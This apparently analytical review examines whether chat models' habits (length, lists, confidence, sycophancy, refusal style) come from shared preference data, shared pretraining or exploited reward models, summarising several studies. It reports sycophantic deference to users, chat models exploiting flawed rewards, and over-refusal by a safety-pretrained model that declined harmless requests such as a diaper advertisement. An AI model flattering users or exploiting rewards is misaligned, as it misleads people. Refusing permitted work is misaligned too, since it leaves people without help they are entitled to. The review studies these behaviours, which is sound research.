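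The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points, for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Effects on an answer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Language models | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions +7; uncertainty or deflection −14; going along with violent or illegal requests −14 |
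| PRISM | 21 language models | Neutral, formal tone +9; definitive opinions −8; declining to give an opinion −14 |
| LMArena | Chat models | Headings, lists and bold text +19; refusals −31 |
| Community Alignment | One language model, prompted to vary its values | Optimism without criticism +12; emphasis on sustainability −34 |
| Reddit | People | Definitive, unqualified answers +8; informal language +7 |

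The preference for confident answers fits the shared-data explanation fairly well. HH-RLHF raters marked down uncertainty, and Reddit users voted for unqualified answers that other people had written, so the preference cannot have come from chat models. All five reward models in the audit by Fein and colleagues also penalised hedging. The PRISM data suggest the opposite preference, but PRISM's raters were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, where they wanted balance, while the audit used questions with right answers.

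The datasets conflict on refusals. LMArena's users voted heavily against them, often in favour of toxic content, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred an answer that declined an unethical request. Open reward models also disagree about refusal style, possibly because they were trained on different mixtures of data. Shared preference data are a weaker explanation for commercial models, because the refusal style they predict depends on the mixture a laboratory used, which outsiders don't know.

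The most consistent preference is for structured answers. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Even so, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of that dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs, so a reward model that favours lists matches the majority's preference but not theirs.

A dataset can also contain a leaning that its raters don't hold. The large penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably doesn't come from hostility to environmental concerns, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant, and a chat model trained on them might learn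 to avoid it.

### From the labels to the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data for all four reward models they audited. They examined pairs in which only one answer had a given feature. The structured answer was preferred in 65.5% of these pairs, and the answer with jargon in 54.4%. If only a few hundred pairs differed in jargon, 54.4% would be within sampling error of an even split. The paper describes the labels as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets. If language models supplied some of the labels, the percentages also reflect those models' preferences.

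Bharadwaj and colleagues then correlated the features with choices on their counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because it shows that people's choices leaned slightly against these features on average, while the reward models' choices leaned towards them.

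Some of this evidence supports the data explanation. The training labels favoured structure and, slightly, jargon, so a reward model could have learned from them to reward both. People disliked jargon in the counterfactual pairs, but in natural pairs it may come with something they value. Suppose that in 100 pairs only one answer uses jargon. In 40 of them that answer is also more accurate, and raters choose it 36 times. In the other 60 the answers are equally accurate, and raters choose the one with jargon 18 times. The answer with jargon wins 54 of the 100 pairs, although raters reject it 70% of the time when the answers are equally accurate.

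A reward model that detects jargon more easily than accuracy would fit these labels by favouring jargon by about 0.16. It would then favour jargon by the same amount in counterfactual pairs, where jargon brings no extra accuracy, and its scores would no longer match the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. More data of the same kind might not help. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however many there are, so a reward model may not distinguish spurious features from relevant ones.

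The bias toward longer answers is harder to explain this way. People mostly rejected the longer version in the counterfactual pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar correlation between human preference and length in the training sample. So raters probably tended to reject longer answers in the training data too, yet the trained reward models favoured them. The models' preference might have come from the roughly 77,500 pairs outside the sample, from other features that accompany length, or from the base models.

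Percentages from natural and counterfactual pairs aren't directly comparable. In natural pairs, other differences between the answers can outweigh formatting, and counterfactual pairs remove most of those differences. Reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs, and people chose it about as often, so the lower rate of 65.5% in the training data doesn't show that the models greatly exaggerated people's preference for structure.

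The best evidence that labels can create a bias comes from an experiment in which only the labels changed. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. The model chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, in which users had mostly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. After 1,000 swaps, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2% on safety, and its accuracy in the other domains stayed within the margin of error.

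Both reward models started from the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. But the experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much a chat model's refusals would have changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used data to change their reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the models further on the edited pairs. This cut the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's from 20.5 points to 10.0. The result shows that data can reduce a bias, but the original bias could still have had another source.

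These results make it hard to treat exploitation and shared data as competing explanations. Suppose a laboratory's private reward model and an open one learn from similar labels and both exaggerate the same weak association. The chat model would then match the open reward model because of the shared data, and it would also have exploited a flawed reward. Shared data could also explain the overlap without exploitation, if both models just reflect what people like. That explanation fits structure best and jargon poorly, since people reject jargon when they see it in isolation.

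### Answers written by chat models

Chat models may also influence reward models. Language models wrote the answers in four of the five datasets in the table above, and they sometimes act as judges too. For Claude 2's reward model, people judged helpfulness and AI judged harmlessness. If the winning answers in a dataset come mostly from a few strong chat models, a reward model may learn to reward those models' style. Its match with a released chat model would then not be evidence of how the chat model acquired the style. OpenAI found a related loop when text mentioning goblins turned up in the fine-tuning data for a later model.

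The way developers generate the answers also limits which preferences the data can show. If both answers in every pair are equally confident, the votes can't show whether raters prefer confidence. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled answers from 21 models with a setting that makes the output more random, and its answers differ in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ in subject and content but much less in style. A reward model trained on PRISM could therefore learn preferences about tone that Community Alignment barely measures.

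Fein and colleagues report that models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are heavily represented in several public sources of preference data, including Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). To test whether reward models favour particular styles, they measured how typical each answer was of a given language model. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, so for model m and an answer y to prompt x they computed

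s(m) = (1 / bytes in y) × Σ log P(next token | x and the answer so far)

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently. A high value may only mean that the answer is ordinary prose that any model would find likely. The researchers therefore subtracted the median value for the other language models in the test:

Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other models

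If Qwen's score for an answer is −0.50 per byte and the median score of the other models is −0.60, then Δs for Qwen is +0.10, which means the answer is more typical of Qwen than of the others.

Fein and colleagues used ten language models in the test: three from the Gemma family, three from Llama and four from Qwen. The answers came from a dataset of 24 language models' responses to real users' prompts. For 2,400 prompts with two answers each, they calculated the rank correlation between Δs and the score from each of their five reward models. The table shows five of the ten language models, and the last row gives the average absolute correlation over all ten.

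| Language model | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
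| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The effects are mostly weak. Squaring a rank correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in reward ranks associated with style. An average correlation near 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 1% of the variation. For individual language models, the correlations reach magnitudes of 0.2 to 0.4, and the largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

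All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A shared base model doesn't explain this, because two of the five started from Llama and the DeBERTa model belongs to neither family. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which started from Qwen3 8B, correlated more strongly with the style of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (+0.17) than with that of Qwen3 8B (+0.06). Shared training data fit this pattern better than a tendency for reward models to favor the style of their own base model.

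DeBERTa does not fit the simplest version of that explanation. It came out in 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it cannot have learned Qwen2.5's style from Qwen2.5's answers. It may have learned to score features highly that many chat models share, or the answers typical of Qwen2.5 may have been better. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style is entangled with content in this test. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, so, like the pooled length correlations, they may partly reflect differences between prompts.

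The measure also doesn't identify which features make an answer typical of a model. A reward model that favours Qwen2.5's style might be rewarding its formatting, confidence, vocabulary or some other feature. The researchers could not run the test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which don't expose the necessary probabilities, so any influence of the most widely used chat models on open reward models remains unmeasured.

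### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Park and colleagues, name wordiness as a recurring result of both this method and reinforcement learning. Supporters of the data explanation can argue that the pairs were enough to produce the habit, since there was no separate reward model to exploit.

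The method still has a reward, however. Rearranging the formula for the best possible policy gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

so the chat model's own probabilities, compared with those of the starting model, define an implied reward for every answer. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out when two of them are compared.

The implied reward fits the same kind of labels as an explicit one, so it can overvalue length for the same reasons. The amplification also remains, because at a small β the chat model must multiply the longer answer's odds many times over to give it even a modest lead in implied reward.

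Training can also make a model more confident than the raters' overall split justifies. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss for one pair is −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded verdict. The loss is 0.69 when the winner's lead in implied reward is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. Because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, a flexible model that trains for long enough can keep widening the lead on each pair it has memorised, even if a second rater would have chosen the other answer. An explicit reward model has the same weakness because it minimises the same loss.

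Wordiness after direct preference training shows that a chat model can become long-winded without a separately trained reward model, but the model may still have exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure how often raters chose the longer answer and check that the model's answers lengthened no more than those choices justified.

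## The case that shared pretraining explains the overlap

Reward models and chat models usually both start from base models, so they begin with whatever those base models learned from the web. If base models already lean towards agreement or a confident tone, reward models and chat models could both keep that leaning without sharing any preference data.

The claim is easiest to defend within one lineage, because a reward model and a chat model that both started from Llama may share biases peculiar to Llama. Shared pretraining can explain why chat models from many companies resemble open reward models from several lineages only if nearly all base models have the same biases, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

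### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten leading open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000, including word fragments, code and emoji. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which an auditor who samples answers could miss.

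One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Base model alone accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens. This probably overstates its influence, because when Christian and colleagues added developer, model size and RewardBench rank to the regression, RewardBench rank explained most of the variance and base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. Ten models are too few to separate these factors well, since the three large Gemma-based models all ranked above the six Llama-based ones on RewardBench.

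The reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Pretraining teaches a model which words are likely, and some of that knowledge may affect the scores.

The same group's later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measures the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. It uses psychologists' lists of words related to agency, or individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion, or relationships (love, friends, family). The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

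As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", both differences reversed. This counts against the explanation that some models simply gave agency words high scores, because they would have done so for either question. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

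A second set of lists, covering moral concepts, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. This looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a value placed on authority.

### The same split in the language models

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they started from should have it too. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had no chat training.

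They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The implied reward from direct preference optimisation compares a trained model with its starting model, and the same formula gives the reward that would turn any one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, a word gets a high implicit reward if Llama is much more likely than Gemma to answer with it. This calculation doesn't require Llama to have been trained from Gemma.

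The raw ratio has a practical problem. Suppose Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log of the ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce that answer. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the log of the ratio is only 1.8. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

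weighted score = ½ (π₁ + π₂) × log (π₂ / π₁)

The scrap of code now scores about 0.000000003 and "Freedom" scores 0.63. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, then compared it with the original. Those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

In a comparison of the small Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol for bold text. The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

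These 21 results are not fully independent, because the pairs reuse the same models and the same question. They also come from instruction-tuned models, so the chat training at Meta and Google could have produced or widened the gap. The direct evidence for pretraining comes from comparing the two small pretrained models.

### Training on the same preferences

The researchers next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same data and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

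On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first 4,000 steps but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, although both models kept learning from the same pairs. Among the finished models, those trained on more data had a smaller gap, and the source of the data made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap.

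A third reward model, built on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others didn't close even with the largest dataset. The researchers still found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The method those developers used is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the model's leanings.

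These experiments show that a reward model's starting point can affect its scores even after substantial training, but not how much of the effect would remain in a lab's private reward model. The researchers trained small models by adjusting only a limited set of added weights, called adapters. Full training on more data might remove more of the difference.

Where such a leaning remains, it can affect a chat model in two ways, because a shared base model can bias both the starting probabilities and the reward. Suppose the starting model gives an agency answer 60% of the time and a communion answer otherwise, and the reward model scores the agency answer 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, training raises the agency answer's share to 80%. From an even start, the same reward would have raised it to 73%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not correct the original leaning.

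Even so, the agency and communion results explain differences between lineages better than they explain a bias that all lineages share. They predict that a chat model built on Llama will resemble Llama-based reward models more than Gemma-based ones. The researchers did not test length, agreement, confidence or refusal, so the case for those features needs other evidence.

### Length

Pretraining is a poor explanation for long answers. Base models often run on past the end of an answer, so they have no clear answer length for a chat model to inherit. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, two reward models that share a Llama base leaned slightly in opposite directions on length within prompts, and something after pretraining must account for that difference. Pretraining might still affect which long answers a model tends to write, but none of the studies described here has tested this.

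### Agreement

Early results conflicted on whether pretrained models are already sycophantic, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

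Another early result suggested that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, increases sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 8B repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the original. Larger models were also more sycophantic.

Newer open models allow a better test because their developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests checkpoints from three of these models on its three sycophancy benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

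| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
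| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. The base models agreed 71 to 72% of the time and the final models 92 to 94%, so about half of the final models' excess over 50% was present before fine-tuning. On the self-image test, scores rose most before preference training, which added at most four points and sometimes lowered them. The base models' replies on this test were often incoherent, and the figures count only the coherent ones.

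These results weaken the idea that preference training creates sycophancy, but much of the increase also comes after pretraining. Fine-tuning data probably accounts for a good part of that later increase. Much of that data came from chat models that had already been through preference training, so a reward could have influenced these models indirectly. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which used no preference reward.

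Yao and colleagues explain some of the disagreement by measuring how strongly a model favors its answer. They gave 13 checkpoints from five lineages multiple-choice questions, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each option. A model's lead is the log of its answer's probability minus the log of the suggested option's probability. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead.

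Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 20%, a difference of 1.1 in log probability. If a user's suggestion shifts that difference by 1.5 towards the wrong answer, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. After chat training, the same model might give the two answers 96% and 1%, a difference of 4.6, and the same shift would leave the right answer more likely. The chat model would look less sycophantic even though the suggestion had shifted the difference by the same amount.

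Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Across ten comparisons between types of suggestion, the difference had the same direction in base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the movement towards the suggested answer may not be deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement did. In three of the five lineages, later training greatly increased the extra weight given to the professor and the user.

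The tendency to back down when a user objects had a different origin in this experiment. After a model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers. The change was present after fine-tuning, and preference training partly reversed it in Tülu 3.

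*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports high rates for base models under rebuttal, which seems to contradict this, but it used escalating rebuttals and had a language model judge free-form replies. A base model that keeps its answer after a bare objection may still shift toward the other side when given a detailed argument.

Compared with Yao and colleagues, Huang and Cai (2026) more often found that models gave way to the user before chat training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, they tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict they had written for it, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already tended to abandon the verdict before chat training, which then raised or lowered that tendency. Abandoning the verdict may have been easier than in Yao and colleagues' experiment because it was not the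 model's own.

The results for OLMo 3 7B also make "pretraining" harder to define. At the end of the main pretraining stage, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than a neutral remark did. Developers then began mid-training, a later stage of the same next-token training, with data that included instructions and answers. Within 2,000 steps, the difference had grown to 59 points. The base model learned this behavior before any official chat training, but apparently from text that resembled chat.

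Huang and Cai also asked whether models from the same base yield to pressure on the same questions. They predicted how strongly each question affected a released model, after accounting for how the models behaved without pressure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, predictions based on the model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error. Predictions based on the shared base model removed at most 15%, and those based on the best model trained from that base in a different way removed at most 44%.

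The study included no reward models. If its result extends to them, a reward model and a chat model from the same base could have similar average rates of sycophancy but favour the user's error on different questions. Pretraining can therefore explain some of a released model's tendency to follow what a user says, but much less of how that tendency varies across questions. Fine-tuning adds a large part of the model's overall sycophancy.

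### Confidence

Evidence on chat models suggests that their poorly calibrated confidence comes from chat training rather than pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite several sources, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for the findings that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that chat training worsens their calibration.

The 2026 measurements on open models fit that history. Chat training made the median lead of a model's answer over its second choice two to 20 times as large, depending on the lineage and the dataset. The released models gave their answers median probabilities of 0.89 to 1.0, well above their accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets and rose by up to 17 points on the fourth, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In both lineages with published intermediate checkpoints, the lead had already grown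 after supervised fine-tuning, so a reward cannot be the only cause of the growth.

Pretraining could contribute to the reward models' bias against hedging phrases. Plain statements of an answer are probably more common in web text than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If reward models give higher scores to common phrases as well as common words, they would give hedged answers lower scores. That would also help explain why the penalty appeared in reward models from different lineages. But Christian and colleagues tested word frequency only in single-token answers, and people in preference datasets also mark hedging down, which could produce the same penalty.

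### Refusal

Base models can refuse harmful requests without any chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base models tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests.

The two kinds of model also appear to use related internal mechanisms. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's activations. The LessWrong post reports that adding or removing the chat model's direction could cause or prevent refusals in a base model.

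Base models may refuse harmful requests because recent web text contains refusals written by ChatGPT. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refuses some. In a reply to readers of *Base LLMs refuse too*, the author reported that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests presented as a plain exchange between a user and an assistant. When the prompt first described the assistant as helpful and polite, it refused all of them, though often clumsily. A base model may refuse partly because it predicts how the assistant in the prompt would behave.

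Newer base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sent 200 such requests to three of them. The Qwen model refused 97.5%, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. Such a wide range would be surprising if all three had learned to refuse just from the same web, so the developers' choices of pretraining data are a more likely cause.

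Some researchers now add refusals to pretraining data on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a user's harmful request and briefly explains why. A model trained on enough of these dialogues could acquire both a tendency to refuse and a particular style of refusal before any preference training.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, a model pretrained for safety, could refuse harmless requests. It declined to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with children's products, and it refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

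Pretraining can thus explain much of whether a chat model refuses, at least in lineages such as Qwen. But the overlap with open reward models is in style, including the reward models' low scores for partial help, and the experiments on base models counted refusals without comparing styles. Where developers have put assistant dialogues into the pretraining data, a shared style would also be hard to attribute to pretraining rather than shared data. Those dialogues reflect someone's judgement about what a good answer looks like, just as preference pairs do.

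## Whether an open reward model can stand in for a private one

Outsiders who suspect that a chat model learned a habit from its reward model can rarely test that reward model, so they test open ones and assume the private one is similar. Some of the evidence on raters and data supports this assumption, but experiments that train chat models on open reward models give reasons to doubt it.

### Reasons to expect a resemblance

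Raters at different laboratories may share tastes, as the shared-data explanation assumes, and some of those tastes are easy to detect. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* collected votes from 6,120 people on answers from 20 chat models. On hard prompts, a rule based only on length matched 59.8% of the votes. The best dedicated reward model matched 66.6%, and one of NVIDIA's large reward models matched 59.3%. Training a reward model on votes like these encourages it to use length as a clue, whichever laboratory does the training.

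Labs also use public data. Anthropic did so for Claude 2's reward model, and NVIDIA has used votes from LMArena. Many labs train their reward models in similar ways.

The best evidence that private reward models resemble open ones is that some biases recur across developers. All five models that Fein and colleagues audited, which come from three developers, penalise hedging. If we treat the developers as independent draws and start with no view of how common the bias is, we can apply Laplace's rule of succession. After finding the bias in n out of n developers, the probability that the next developer's models have it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 80% for three developers.

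That figure is probably too high for a private reward model, because a laboratory may have looked for the bias and corrected it. The same reasoning is of little use for length, because open reward models differ in the direction of their length bias.

### Training on open reward models

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its usefulness in practice. In their first experiment, the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering areas such as math, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark results of the answers it picked.

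The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak chat model because stronger ones answered so many prompts correctly that the choice between their answers mattered less. The correlation may therefore not hold for stronger models.

The second experiment used proximal policy optimisation to train the same fine-tuned model, with 17 reward models and β = 0.05. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The two results columns in the table use different sets of tests, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

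| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

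Among the nine well-matched reward models, chat model results levelled off as RewardBench 2 scores rose. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a chat model averaging 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a chat model averaging 59.8. The benchmark helped to identify very poor reward models but not to rank the good ones.

The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But in reinforcement learning, they improved the chat model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the well-matched group. When only the prompts differed, the gain was 2.9 to 4.4 points.

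The lineages were fairly close. The three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its base model and tokenizer with Tülu 3 8B but went through different chat training at Meta. One of the three was trained on the same preference data as most of the well-matched group, so the data alone did not determine the result. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues did not try reward models with other tokenizers, which are harder to use with this training method.

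Almost any open reward model is probably less closely related to ChatGPT or Claude than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is to Tülu 3, which shares its base model. Training a closed model on an unrelated open reward model might therefore produce something quite unlike the released version. Anyone who uses such a reward model to predict a closed model's behaviour is relying on a resemblance that had already weakened between two models with the same base.

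But these experiments measured capability, not bias. A chat model can become wordier or more confident without changing its math score, so models with similar test results could still differ greatly in style. A reward model that barely improves test results might still pass on its bias against hedging.

The difference between the two experiments also matters for audits. An audit scores finished text, much as best-of-N sampling does. In reinforcement learning, the chat model keeps changing, so the reward model scores answers increasingly unlike those it was tested on. An audit is therefore probably a better guide to which existing answers a reward model would select than to what a chat model would learn from it.

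### Whether a more specific test predicts better

A general benchmark may be the wrong test for predicting how a reward model affects the model trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a fine-tuned Tülu 3 model with 17 reward models that differed in base model and training data. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark, which was closer to the tasks, explained more than 60%. By analogy, a direct test of hedging should predict changes in hedging better than a reward model's overall rank does.

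Other results are less encouraging. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could recognise answers suited to a particular user. They then used six of them, from the Llama and InternLM families, to train a small Qwen model, so none shared the chat model's lineage. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the Qwen model's performance was 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling. The researchers consider these correlations strong, and they were higher than those for two rival benchmarks, but with only six reward models they could easily be due to chance.

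Accuracy can also mislead because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and others help. Measures that allow for this usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The base model a reward model is built on may affect which answers it ranks highly, as well as how useful it is in training. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models did, even among reward models trained on the same preference data. A private reward model built on a laboratory's own chat model may therefore favour that model's style in a way that no Llama-based or Qwen-based reward model would reproduce.

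### What developers reward now

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe training on a mixture of reward signals, whereas the comparison so far assumes a single learned score. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. It also said that the choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves.

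*GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, describes three kinds of reward for general training: fixed rules, learned reward models, and generative reward models. Generative reward models are language models that write an evaluation before or instead of giving a number, and the paper describes them as harder to exploit but less consistent. GLM-5's developers also used answers written by human experts as examples of good style. Kimi K2 judges its own answers against written criteria.

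*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) says that training on checkable answers or written rubrics is now a standard stage. Its own experiments used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula that converts a score gap and β into a final share of answers doesn't apply to them.

When a reward has several parts, a bias in one of them may have little effect or even be reversed. If the total is a weighted sum of a learned score and a correctness check, the gap between two answers is

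D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the gaps on each part and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose a confident wrong answer leads a hedged right one by 0.5 on the learned score and trails it by 1 on the check. With equal weights of 0.5, D is −0.25, so training favours the right answer. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, D is +0.2, and training favours the wrong one. An outsider who had measured d₁ perfectly would still need the weights to know which way the chat model would move.

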